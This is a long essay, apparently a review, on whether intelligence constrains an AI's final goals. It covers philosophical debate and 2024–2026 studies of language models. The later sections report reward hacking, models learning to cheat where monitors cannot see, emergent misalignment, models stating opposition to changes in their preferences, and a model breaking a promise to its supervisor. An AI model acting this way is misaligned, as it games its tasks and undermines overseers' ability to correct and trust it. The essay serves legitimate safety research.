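This answer is hard to accept. Some hunger strikers starve to death for a political cause, so even the drive to eat doesn't always govern what people do. The answer also implies that most of what people value is only a means to food, air and similar things. A father who sits beside his sick daughter all night is not doing it to get food or air. If his love for her is a final goal, at least some human final goals begin during a person's life, and others may end.

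The other answer is that people and machines may acquire their goals differently. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dung argues that the reward function comes from outside the system and appears to determine its final goal, if "goal" is used loosely to describe patterns in behaviour. Training can make a system extremely good at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Designers wanted some game-playing systems to play the game properly, but the systems learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible objective.

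This answer is better because it gives a reason why people might revise their goals when machines don't. But it applies only to systems trained in this way, and the systems that went round in circles could do little except play games. Dung himself leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce a machine that solves many complicated real-world problems. If only certain rewards can, broad ability would indirectly limit a machine's goals.

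### Whether the thesis excludes reflection

Müller and Cannon interpret the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. They therefore consider the thesis much stronger than just denying the Kantian idea that more intelligent beings would automatically be more ethical.

The orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and the ability to reflect to be closely related, as a simple example shows. Suppose that agents have low, medium or high intelligence and one of three final goals: making paperclips, winning at Go or relieving suffering. Suppose also that all nine combinations are possible, and that the ability to reflect depends entirely on intelligence, so that agents with low intelligence have none, those with medium intelligence have some, and those with high intelligence have a great deal. The thesis is still true in this example because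 every level of intelligence can occur with every goal.

The thesis is false only if some of the nine boxes are empty. Some would be empty if, for instance, every highly intelligent agent used its ability to reflect, concluded that paperclips are worthless, and changed its goal. The ability to reflect guarantees none of these three steps. An agent might leave the ability unused, use it and keep its goal, or use it and choose a worse goal. In the online discussion, Müller suggested that the results of reflection would at least not be random. A reader replied that reflective machines might all reach the same conclusion and still regard humans as evil creatures who had enslaved them.

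The distinction also came up in a discussion of *a rejection of the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One participant suggested that general cognition might require self-reflection, and with it the ability to question one's goals. Another agreed that anything superintelligent could probably reflect on itself in some sense, but asked why this would be a problem for the thesis. Both points can be correct. If all highly intelligent agents must be able to question their goals, AIXI is a poor model of any general intelligence that people could create. The paperclip maximizer could still be one of those agents, provided it still wanted paperclips after questioning its goal.

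A paperclip maximizer can judge thousands of subgoals by the number of paperclips they lead to without ever judging that criterion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defines values as "the criteria that determine which goals are worth pursuing". This definition can obscure the distinction, because any agent with values may seem to be already judging whether its goals are worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon therefore often disagree with their critics less than it seems. The two philosophers make a good case that a mind with all our cognitive abilities could think about whether its goals were worth having, and Häggström and Dung accept this. The critics also have a good case that such thinking need not change what the mind wants, and Müller and Cannon do not show that it would. When Müller and Cannon restated the standard argument online, they said that a superintelligence would have to be out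 of human control and able to have any goal, and that being able to have any goal had to exclude reflection. Most of the disagreement comes from this last requirement, because the critics mean only that an agent could have any goal, whether or not it reflects.

The standard argument could avoid the ambiguity by using only instrumental intelligence. Its premises would be that a machine much better than people at achieving goals in the real world may escape their control, and that such a machine could have a goal incompatible with human survival. Its conclusion would be that this is a danger. This version uses "intelligence" in one sense and does not depend on whether the machine can reflect.

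### The argument from introspection

Another argument is that a machine would question its goal as part of pursuing it. A machine that wanted to improve itself would have good reason to inspect its own code, since its designers were less capable and might have made mistakes. There it would find a description of its goal. People can distinguish a goal from a description of a goal, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. It would then have to ask whether the description was correct. It might try to find out what its designers had meant, or begin a long investigation of morality.

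This argument assumes that the machine's true goal is something other than what its code makes it pursue. Suppose a programmer wants to calculate factorials, so that 4 gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, but writes a program that adds the numbers and gives 10. The program will not correct itself. A superintelligent program could read the same code and recognize the mistake, but it would have a reason to correct it only if it already wanted to do what the programmer intended.

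The same point applies to people. In one thought experiment, aliens arrive and prove that they designed human DNA. They explain that they meant us to torture our families, but a misprint made us love them instead, and they have brought a machine that will correct the error. Almost everyone would refuse to use it, and would be right to say that the aliens' intention is only a fact about how humans came to exist.

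The writer who proposed the argument on an online forum accepted the main criticisms after discussing it with readers. He had pictured an agent's goal and its intelligence as two separate devices, with the intelligence able to examine the goal. He came to think this was a mistake, because the reasoning that inspects a goal may also be carrying it out. He still thought a sufficiently powerful machine might change its own desires, but he no longer expected to be able to predict what they would become.

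The argument works better for a machine with vague instructions, such as "help people", because its designers' intentions would be useful evidence of its goal.

### Müller's claim about rational agents

In the 2025 survey chapter *Philosophy of AI*, Müller writes that "a rational agent needs to reflect on the goals to pursue". The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, but this claim is about rationality, so it more directly contradicts the view that an agent can act rationally without examining its own goals. Müller also suggests that there may be more to intelligence than instrumental rationality.

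In the chapter, Müller says that general intelligence involves two kinds of reflection on goals. An agent has to consider which of its goals matters now, such as food or shelter, and also which goals it should pursue.

A person can choose between food and shelter without judging her final goals. Suppose a hiker is lost on a cold evening and wants only to survive the night. Her chance of surviving is 0.6 if she looks for food and 0.9 if she builds a shelter, so she should build the shelter. If she also wants a meal for its own sake, she has to decide how much extra risk it is worth, but she can do this by comparing how strongly she wants the meal and how strongly she wants to survive, without asking whether survival is worth wanting.

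The chapter connects reflection on goals mainly with responsibility and gives little argument that an agent would choose irrationally if it never considered which goals it should pursue. Müller says it is an open question whether something that isn't alive can have "real goals", which matter to the system itself and which it recognizes as important after reflection. He argues that without such reflection, AI systems would not be moral agents and nothing would deserve the name "machine ethics".

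That may be correct, but a system can choose well among its options without being a moral agent, as Frankfurt's wanton could. Müller describes the will, in Frankfurt's sense, as the ability to overrule one's preferences by rational thought, although Frankfurt distinguished the will from reason more sharply.

Müller also emphasizes that real agents have limited time and memory, so they have to decide how much thought to give each choice. He cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called the general difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". An agent that examined every goal before acting would have the same problem. A paramedic at a car crash does not stop to ask whether saving lives is worthwhile, and she would be a worse paramedic if she did. She might have thought about it before she took the job, but a colleague who never had could choose the same treatment for the same medical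 reasons.

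## Whether knowing moral truths would change a machine's goals

Critics of Müller and Cannon replied that a machine could examine its goals and still keep them. This reply is weakest if there are moral truths the machine could discover and if knowing a moral truth always motivates the knower. In that case, a superintelligence that began by wanting paperclips would learn that killing people for wire is wrong and would stop wanting to do it.

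Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, noted that people new to the subject often suggest that knowing moral truths would change a machine's goals. He guessed that they were wrong but would not rule the idea out, since nobody had proved the orthogonality thesis deductively. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, listed moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard account of what a superintelligence would want, but judged the criticisms "far from conclusive".

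### Three premises

In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström set out what the objection needs:

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
3. Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths will act on them.

He calls the combination of these three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if all three are true, most of his own case for stable goals fails, and we should expect a superintelligent paperclip maximizer to stop trying to make paperclips.

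The argument fails without moral realism because the machine can learn about many moral standards, but none of them is true. Häggström imagines the Go-playing machine discovering that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. It could accept either finding and go ahead anyway, because its goal concerns Go.

If moral truths are not always knowable, there could be some that no machine ever finds. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died, for example, but no amount of intelligence will recover that number now. And if internalism is false, a machine could know that killing is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it.

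The second premise needs strengthening too, because a machine that could learn moral truths might avoid learning them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, raises this problem for humans. If moral beliefs motivate people, they may prefer not to learn truths that would move them to act against their own interests. The essay suggests this may be why many of us dislike lectures about our duty to give to charity.

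A paperclip maximizer could have the same reason to stay ignorant. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips if it doesn't study ethics. It thinks a thorough study of ethics has a 0.2 chance of converting it, after which it would make only a thousand. The expected total if it studies ethics is 0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 800,200, which is less than a million, so it doesn't. Anyone who relies on the argument must therefore add that a very intelligent mind would encounter moral truths whatever it was doing, and would not foresee them in time to avoid them.

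If the strengthened argument succeeded, the orthogonality thesis would be false, at least for minds that had been intelligent long enough to learn the moral truth. The no-reflection claim might still be true, because a machine could learn a moral truth while studying its customers, be moved by it, and choose well from then on without ever asking whether its goals were worth having.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

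Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. Dung cites the answers of the metaethicists, who specialize in the nature of morality. Most of them (65.35 per cent) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more evenly divided on moral motivation, with 41.18 per cent for internalism and 44.80 per cent for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. The split was similar among all 1,429 philosophers who answered that question, with 41.01 per cent for internalism and 39.33 per cent for externalism, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*.

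The two figures, 65 and 41 per cent, allow for anything from about 7 to 41 per cent of metaethicists accepting both realism and internalism. The share would be about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) if realists were exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely to be externalists, which would make the share lower. This connection makes sense because someone who thinks that moral facts are as independent of us as facts about rocks will find it easier to believe that a person could know them and not care.

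Even the right figure would measure only opinion among one group of specialists, not the probability that a superintelligence would be moral. The survey had no question about whether moral truths are knowable, and many who call themselves internalists hold a weaker view than the argument requires.

### Internalism and the amoralist

Strong internalism, in the version Dung considers, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason, or some motivation, to do it. Conditional internalism restricts this claim to people who meet a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. For example, a severely depressed man might judge that he ought to visit his mother but feel no inclination to go. His case is a problem for strong internalism about motivation, but a conditional internalist can say that he would feel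 the inclination if he were well.

The conditional version of internalism is of little use against the orthogonality thesis. A machine that wants only paperclips hardly meets the condition if the condition is psychological normality. If it is practical rationality, the objector has to show that the machine is practically rational, but whether an agent with a worthless goal can be fully rational is part of the dispute. Many internalists also accept that stronger desires can override moral motivation. Dung therefore grants his opponents the strong version and argues that even this does not help them.

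Dung's argument relies on the amoralist, whom philosophers usually bring up against internalism. An amoralist understands morality very well in theory. She can say which acts are wrong, gives others sound advice, and may be a professor of ethics, but her moral knowledge doesn't motivate her at all. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On one account, which goes back to R. M. Hare, the amoralist uses "ought" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory. On another, she has not fully mastered the concept. On both accounts, whether her judgement is genuine does not depend on how intelligent she is.

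Dung concludes that internalism limits what we may call a sincere moral judgement and does not predict how anyone will behave. Similarly, bachelors are unmarried by definition, but this does not stop them from marrying. A superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this would not protect anyone.

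The reply also makes it hard to hold the second and third premises together, because the argument works only if "know" means the same thing in both. If knowing that killing is wrong includes being moved not to kill, skill at prediction and argument does not guarantee that a machine will know it. If knowing it means only being able to give and defend the right answers, intelligence may well guarantee it, but internalism no longer implies that the machine will care.

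### A stronger form of internalism

Dung's reply does not seem to work against what Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate any being that understands it. Yudkowsky says that the orthogonality thesis flatly contradicts this view. He says most modern internalists instead hold something like the view that when I call an act right, part of what I claim is that it motivates me. That is compatible with a machine that never calls anything right in that sense.

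He lists several ways to resolve the conflict. One could look for a hidden flaw in the description of the paperclip maximizer, or refuse to call it intelligent even while it builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy. One could say that it does not truly understand rightness, although it predicts exactly what people will say about right and wrong. One could also claim that this lack of understanding would make it less capable. Finally, one could conclude that nothing is right, since no argument moves every possible mind, or give up universalist internalism.

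Dung's reply amounts to saying that the machine does not truly understand. Suppose a machine passes every ethics exam, predicts jury verdicts, and talks a man out of robbing his sister, all to make more paperclips. A universalist internalist can insist that it still does not understand what is wrong with robbery. That protects the definition but does not change the machine's behavior, so Dung's reply succeeds.

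The universalist could instead claim that no such machine is possible, because any mind able to do all these things would be motivated by what it understood. Dung's reply doesn't address this claim, which would refute the orthogonality thesis if true. But the claim is about how minds work, so its defenders can't establish it by defining "right". They would need evidence that a mind can't have these abilities without the motive. Yudkowsky points to AIXI-tl, which would keep choosing actions by expected reward whatever it learned about morality. AIXI-tl is a clear counterexample in theory, but it needs so much computing power that we can learn little from it about the machines people could build.

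Yudkowsky also explains why the machine's indifference to morality is no evidence that nothing is right. When it dismantles a person for materials, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. It never works on the question of what is justified, so its success is no evidence about the answer. Similarly, a calculator that totals a tax bill without considering fairness doesn't show that the tax is unfair.

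### Petersen on learning a final goal

Petersen argues that a machine working out exactly what its goal was would end up reconciling everyone's goals. This argument doesn't depend on moral facts having motivating power, but Petersen still has to explain how anything could learn a final goal. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to show what its final goal was all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet when Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, most readers think his goals have changed for the better.

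Petersen's solution to the puzzle is that coherence can guide the machine, because it has enough content to do so but is too formal to count as a goal itself. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still listed the puzzle among the philosophical problems facing anyone who wants machines to learn human values.

One of his models is a proposal by Daniel Dewey that Bostrom took up. The machine considers many possible utility functions rather than following a fixed one. It estimates how likely each is to be right and averages their scores. Suppose a machine told to make paperclips thinks there is a 0.7 chance that only usable paperclips count and a 0.3 chance that any bent wire of the right shape does. It can turn the whole world into a million pieces of bent wire, or supply offices with 400,000 paperclips.

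| | Only usable ones count (0.7) | Any bent wire counts (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the world | 0 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Supply offices | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The machine supplies the offices, and people survive because paperclips are useless without people to use them. If the machine had assigned a probability below 0.6 to the view that only usable paperclips count, it would have turned the world into paperclips.

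In this example, the outcome depends heavily on the rule the machine uses to decide which candidate is right. If the rule is to find out what the people who gave the instruction wanted, the machine will probably be safe, but its builders supplied the concern for people when they wrote the rule. If the rule is to match the shape of a sample paperclip, the same coherent reasoning may lead to disaster. Petersen acknowledges that how to specify such a rule is a mystery.

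Petersen needs a further argument to get from the builders' wishes to everybody's, since a builder might want to harm others. He draws on the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, who tried to extend people's concern for their own futures to concern for others. The usual objection is that I benefit later from a sacrifice for my future self, but not from one for a stranger. Petersen answers that this objection depends on a sharp line between one person and another, and that no such line exists for software that can be copied and merged.

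Copying blurs the line between a machine and its copies. A paperclip maximizer running in two hundred factories might treat all its copies as itself because they all make paperclips, but that gives it no reason to treat a person it plans to use for iron the same way. Petersen replies that while a machine is still learning its goal, even the line between its goal and other people's is unclear. But a goal can still fall clearly on one side of an unclear line.

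### Railton on growing up among others

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, bases his argument on how children learn. Infants get little direct instruction in language or morals. They watch the people around them for thousands of hours and try to predict what will happen. At first they may use their own minds as a guide to other people's, but this leads to wrong predictions, so they learn to represent what others want and believe separately from their own wants and beliefs. Railton compares this to the way foraging animals build maps that are not centred on themselves. By the age of three or four, children question rules from people in authority that they think are harmful or unfair.

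Railton thinks adults make moral judgements with the same predictive models. He tests this by giving his students variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. In one case, you can save them only by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. In another, you wave the five workers aside, but a sixth man sees the signal too, steps onto the track and dies. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the students say you should not beckon, while 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave. Most would trust a roommate less after learning that he had beckoned, but no less if he had waved. Railton suggests that the students are asking what kind of person would do such a thing.

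He also argues that general intelligence depends on cooperation. No known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games in a narrowly selfish way, though manipulative people can do well by exploiting a trusting community. A fleet of self-driving cars would learn faster if the cars pooled their data than if each used only its own. He hopes a superintelligence would see that people are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if it had grown up among them.

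This is good evidence that moral understanding and general understanding share methods in human beings. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a confidence trickster also needs to know that beckoning destroys trust and waving doesn't. Railton says that to show something like empathy, a machine must be good at modelling other people's states and must give their goals intrinsic weight when it decides what to do. His account of learning explains how a machine could meet the first requirement but gives no clear reason for it to meet the second.

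The argument from cooperation has a similar gap. The cars that pool their data need to trust one another, but they can do that without caring about pedestrians. A thousand copies of one paperclip maximizer could share everything they learned and never cheat one another, since they would all have the same goal. A paperclip maximizer would also cooperate with people for as long as they had something to offer it. Railton's argument is strongest for machines that learn socially and stay dependent on people with different goals, so it is better read as advice about how to develop machines than as a reason to expect any superintelligence to be moral.

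### Seeing that pleasure is worth pursuing

A simpler argument for convergence is that a mind far more capable than ours should be able to find moral truths by the same general reasoning it would use to master calculus and prove theorems about abstract objects. These would include the truth that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would be strange for the mind to keep making paperclips once it saw this. People seem to have done something similar. Evolution favoured those who left descendants, yet some of us have reasoned our way to caring about strangers and animals.

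Dung reports a historical version of the argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Most leading researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Their intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong, but many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent reasons to go that were unrelated to their ability. They were also humans who already cared about other people, so their example is weak evidence about a mind that doesn't.

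The comparison with mathematics fails for the same reason as the earlier comparison with believing that 2 + 2 = 5. Valuing only paperclips need not lead to the contradictions and spoiled plans that a mathematical mistake causes. Reasoning can make a machine's views more coherent without making pleasure its goal, since a coherent set of views can be built around either paperclips or pleasure.

Defenders of the argument can reply, probably as their best answer, that we know pleasure is good by feeling it rather than by checking our views for contradictions. A machine would then have to feel pleasure itself or be willing to trust us that it is good. Even a machine that felt pleasure and came to want more might want only its own. Many people enjoy a warm bed without being troubled that someone is sleeping in a doorway across the street. To get from valuing one's own pleasure to valuing everyone's,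 the argument must assume that the difference between oneself and others doesn't matter, which was also the difficult step for Petersen.

### Where reflection might settle

Machines might keep whatever goals they start with, or they might all become moral. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that these are two ends of a range. We can picture a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine reflects and may come to rest. The orthogonality thesis suggests that most points are possible resting places, while the three premises about moral truth suggest that there is only one. Häggström adds that there might be some number in between, or none if the goal never stopped moving.

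A toy model makes the options easier to compare. A machine gives human welfare a weight w, from 0 to 1, and gives the rest to paperclips. Each round of reflection changes w by a fixed rule.

| What one round of reflection does to w | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | Stays at 0.4 | Stays at 0.6 |
| Moves it halfway to 1 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| Replaces it with 3w² − 2w³ | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1 |
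| Replaces it with 1 − w | Alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 | Alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 |

Under the third rule, any machine that starts above 0.5 ends up wholly devoted to human welfare, and any machine that starts below it ends up wholly devoted to paperclips. Häggström says that if real machines behaved like this, the main task in AI safety would be to find out which resting places are good and to start a machine where it will drift towards one of them. Safety researchers would have less freedom than if every goal stayed fixed. They also could not leave the machine to find the right goal, as they could if there were only one resting place and it was good.

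Bostrom's thesis does not strictly imply that most goals are stable. Under the third rule, a highly intelligent machine could have a weight of 0.4 that is still falling to 0. Whether a goal would last is a separate question about goal preservation.

Agreement among people today is weak evidence that their moral views would eventually converge. Forethought compares these views to walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there is no objective truth about this, Forethought argues, they have little reason to reach the same answer.

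### What true morality might require

Even if every superintelligence settled on the true morality, people might not survive. Häggström's example is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine acting on this view would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so it would turn our atoms into hedonium too.

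The risk that a superintelligence would destroy humanity depends on how likely the three premises are to be true. If p is the probability that all three are true, and the chance of destruction is m if they are and r if they are not, the total risk is (1 − p) × r + p × m. With p at 0.2, r at 0.1 and m at 0.05, this comes to 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. Häggström, who is sceptical of the premises, concludes that they lower the risk but do not remove it.

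Dung says that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Bostrom is reluctant to go that far. He suggests leaving the Milky Way for people and other animals and letting a machine convert the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so he thinks someone could prefer this arrangement and still give morality great weight.

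Häggström doubts it, because the two plans differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, and he thinks this makes the other galaxies irrelevant to the choice. The preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings, when the same space could have held 10^45 even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be a far greater wrong than anything people have ever done. He suggests that excusing it by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Even so, he admits that he shares Bostrom's preference.

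Häggström also describes a case in which no preserve would be allowed. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total of enjoyment minus suffering is then zero, which requires that there be no sentient beings, so a machine that discovered this and acted on it would try to exterminate them. Most people report being happy more often than not, but he points out that evolution may have left us badly deluded about that.

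## Whether capability fixes values in trained models, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has built the superintelligence that Petersen, Railton and Häggström argue about, but researchers can test language models, which already reason about almost any subject people write about. Developers train these models in stages (Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*). A model first learns to predict text from the web, in pretraining, and then practises tasks in about a million environments, in reinforcement learning. Either stage could give the model values along with skills.

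Bostrom's thesis is only that capability and a bad goal can go together, so one capable model with a bad goal would be enough to show it. Most of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 is about a separate question, how often training produces such a model.

### What a reward can teach

In a 2024 paper, Dung said that to refute the orthogonality thesis, critics would have to show that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. He thought the range of rewards that systems can learn to earn was evidence against such a link, since even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to pursue a high score in a video game.

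He notes that in practice the reward must not be too sparse. Suppose engineers reward a novice program only for proving a hard theorem, and each attempt has a one in a million chance of success. After a hundred thousand attempts, the program has less than a one in ten chance of having earned any reward, so it will probably have learned nothing. But if the engineers first trained it on easier problems, it might pursue the theorem very well. A goal can therefore be almost impossible to train into a machine directly, even if a capable machine could pursue it well.

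Dung also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a well-known counterexample in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Engineers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since one reward and one level of skill were compatible with two goals, but it undermines the idea that engineers choose a machine's goal when they choose its reward. Tarsney treats the difficulty of giving machines the right goals as a separate premise from the thesis, and says it is unclear whether the problem will be hard.

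More capable models still "hack" their rewards, meaning that they score highly without doing the task as their developers intended. According to Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, these hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have become more capable. Understanding a task's purpose better has evidently not been enough to make models do the task as intended.

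Hu and colleagues also tested a way to remove the habit. If developers penalize the hacks that an automated monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Their method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and then deletes that set. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion prevented hacks, including some that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. This is modest evidence that engineers can remove a tendency to cheat without removing the skill that came with it, at least in small models.

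These results don't settle the question Dung left open, whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce broad ability. The models with broad ability were all first trained on human text, so they don't show that an arbitrary reward could have produced that ability from scratch. Dung adds that the final goal of a system trained only to predict is harder to identify, and that some philosophers deny such a system has goals at all.

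### Broad changes from narrow training

A little extra training on one subject often changes a model's conduct on other subjects, which we would not expect if capability fixed its values. For instance, a model that learns to write code with security holes may begin to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined why narrow, harmful training damages a model's behavior broadly but unevenly. They varied the learning schedule and found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow lesson equally well while behaving better elsewhere. The model's internal activity on a test question before the harmful training helped predict how well or badly the retrained model would answer that question. They also compared how the training changed the model's internal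 activity on the training examples and on the test questions, and found moderate to high overlap.

So the narrow training and the broad misconduct seem to involve some of the same internal mechanisms, and what a model was like before retraining partly determines where it goes wrong. This suggests that some bad characters are much easier to bring out of a given model than others, which bears on how likely a model is to end up with particular values. It bears on whether a capable model can have bad values only as far as the retrained model keeps its abilities. Even then, hostile answers are weak evidence of a hostile final goal, because a model can give them without planning anything.

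Narrow training can also improve conduct broadly. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, raised a model's scores on several other tests of conduct. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, training it for 100 steps on a total of 51,200 answers. The model's conduct improved on subjects outside its training, and instructions to play a bad character had less effect. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

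*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, without a standard set by developers. The model answered questions about itself, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. It scored each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and training used that score as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models behaved very differently. One talked like a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. One learned to say that its own answer was complete, well structured and worthy of full marks.

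The models in this experiment received the same amount of training but developed very different characters, which is roughly what one would expect if the thesis were true. However, Zhong calls it a toy project, and some runs ended in strings of hyphenated nonsense, so the final models were not all equally capable. The experiment also can't show whether a far more capable model would have settled on one character.

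### Preferences that grow more alike

Jessica Taylor expected stronger agents to have more consistent preferences without all wanting the same things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested both parts of this idea in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

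Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 on average and their variances sum to 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. The more closely a model's choices fit this formula, the more it behaves as if it had a utility function.

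The fit improved with scale. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular in a quarter of these sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models' preferences were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility for them more than 60 per cent of the time.

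Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow any ranking of outcomes, so a model that ranked everyone's death highest could pass all of these tests. This coherence is therefore not evidence about whether bad goals are possible or likely.

The second finding, that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more similar utilities, is harder to reconcile with the expectation that goals vary freely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain their models on much the same text. If so, more capable models would agree more because they have learned that text more thoroughly, including its mistakes. To find out whether capability itself makes values converge, researchers would need to compare equally capable models trained on very different texts.

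The values these models converged on were also not clearly good. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force, though some capable ones were exceptions. The models' preference for non-coercive power was moderate and did not change with scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

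These exchange rates can exaggerate a model's preference between countries, because they come from a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If the curves for two countries are equally steep, a rate of ten to one means that nationality affected the model's utility as much as saving ten people instead of one. If the model is not very sensitive to the number of lives, a slight preference between countries will therefore produce a very large exchange rate.

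Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models responded to futures in which their present preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these futures, especially when the reversal concerned something they valued strongly, as Omohundro's argument for goal preservation would predict. But stating a dislike of change is much weaker than resisting it, and the researchers found no sign that the models actively resisted. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for the much more capable ones in use now.

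All this is evidence about which preferences trained models are likely to state. If developers keep using similar text, their models will probably keep stating similar preferences. The orthogonality thesis would be in doubt only if no training could have produced a capable model with different preferences.

### Doing what the grader wants

Whenever good behaviour scores well, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, and observed whether the models' behaviour changed.

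They did this with invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy of a model might learn from thousands of these that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership insists on double ones. A second copy would learn the reverse. If the model mainly aims to satisfy the grader, the two copies will write code in opposite styles. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, because the models might otherwise have imitated the behavior they read about.

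The documents had to mention two opposing parties. In early trials they mentioned only one, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership supported European law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the model gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership, then tested whether they could identify whom each version was trained to please. They always could on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed on average to lean slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

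They then applied the method to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a run that developed o3's abilities without any safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against European law.

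The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

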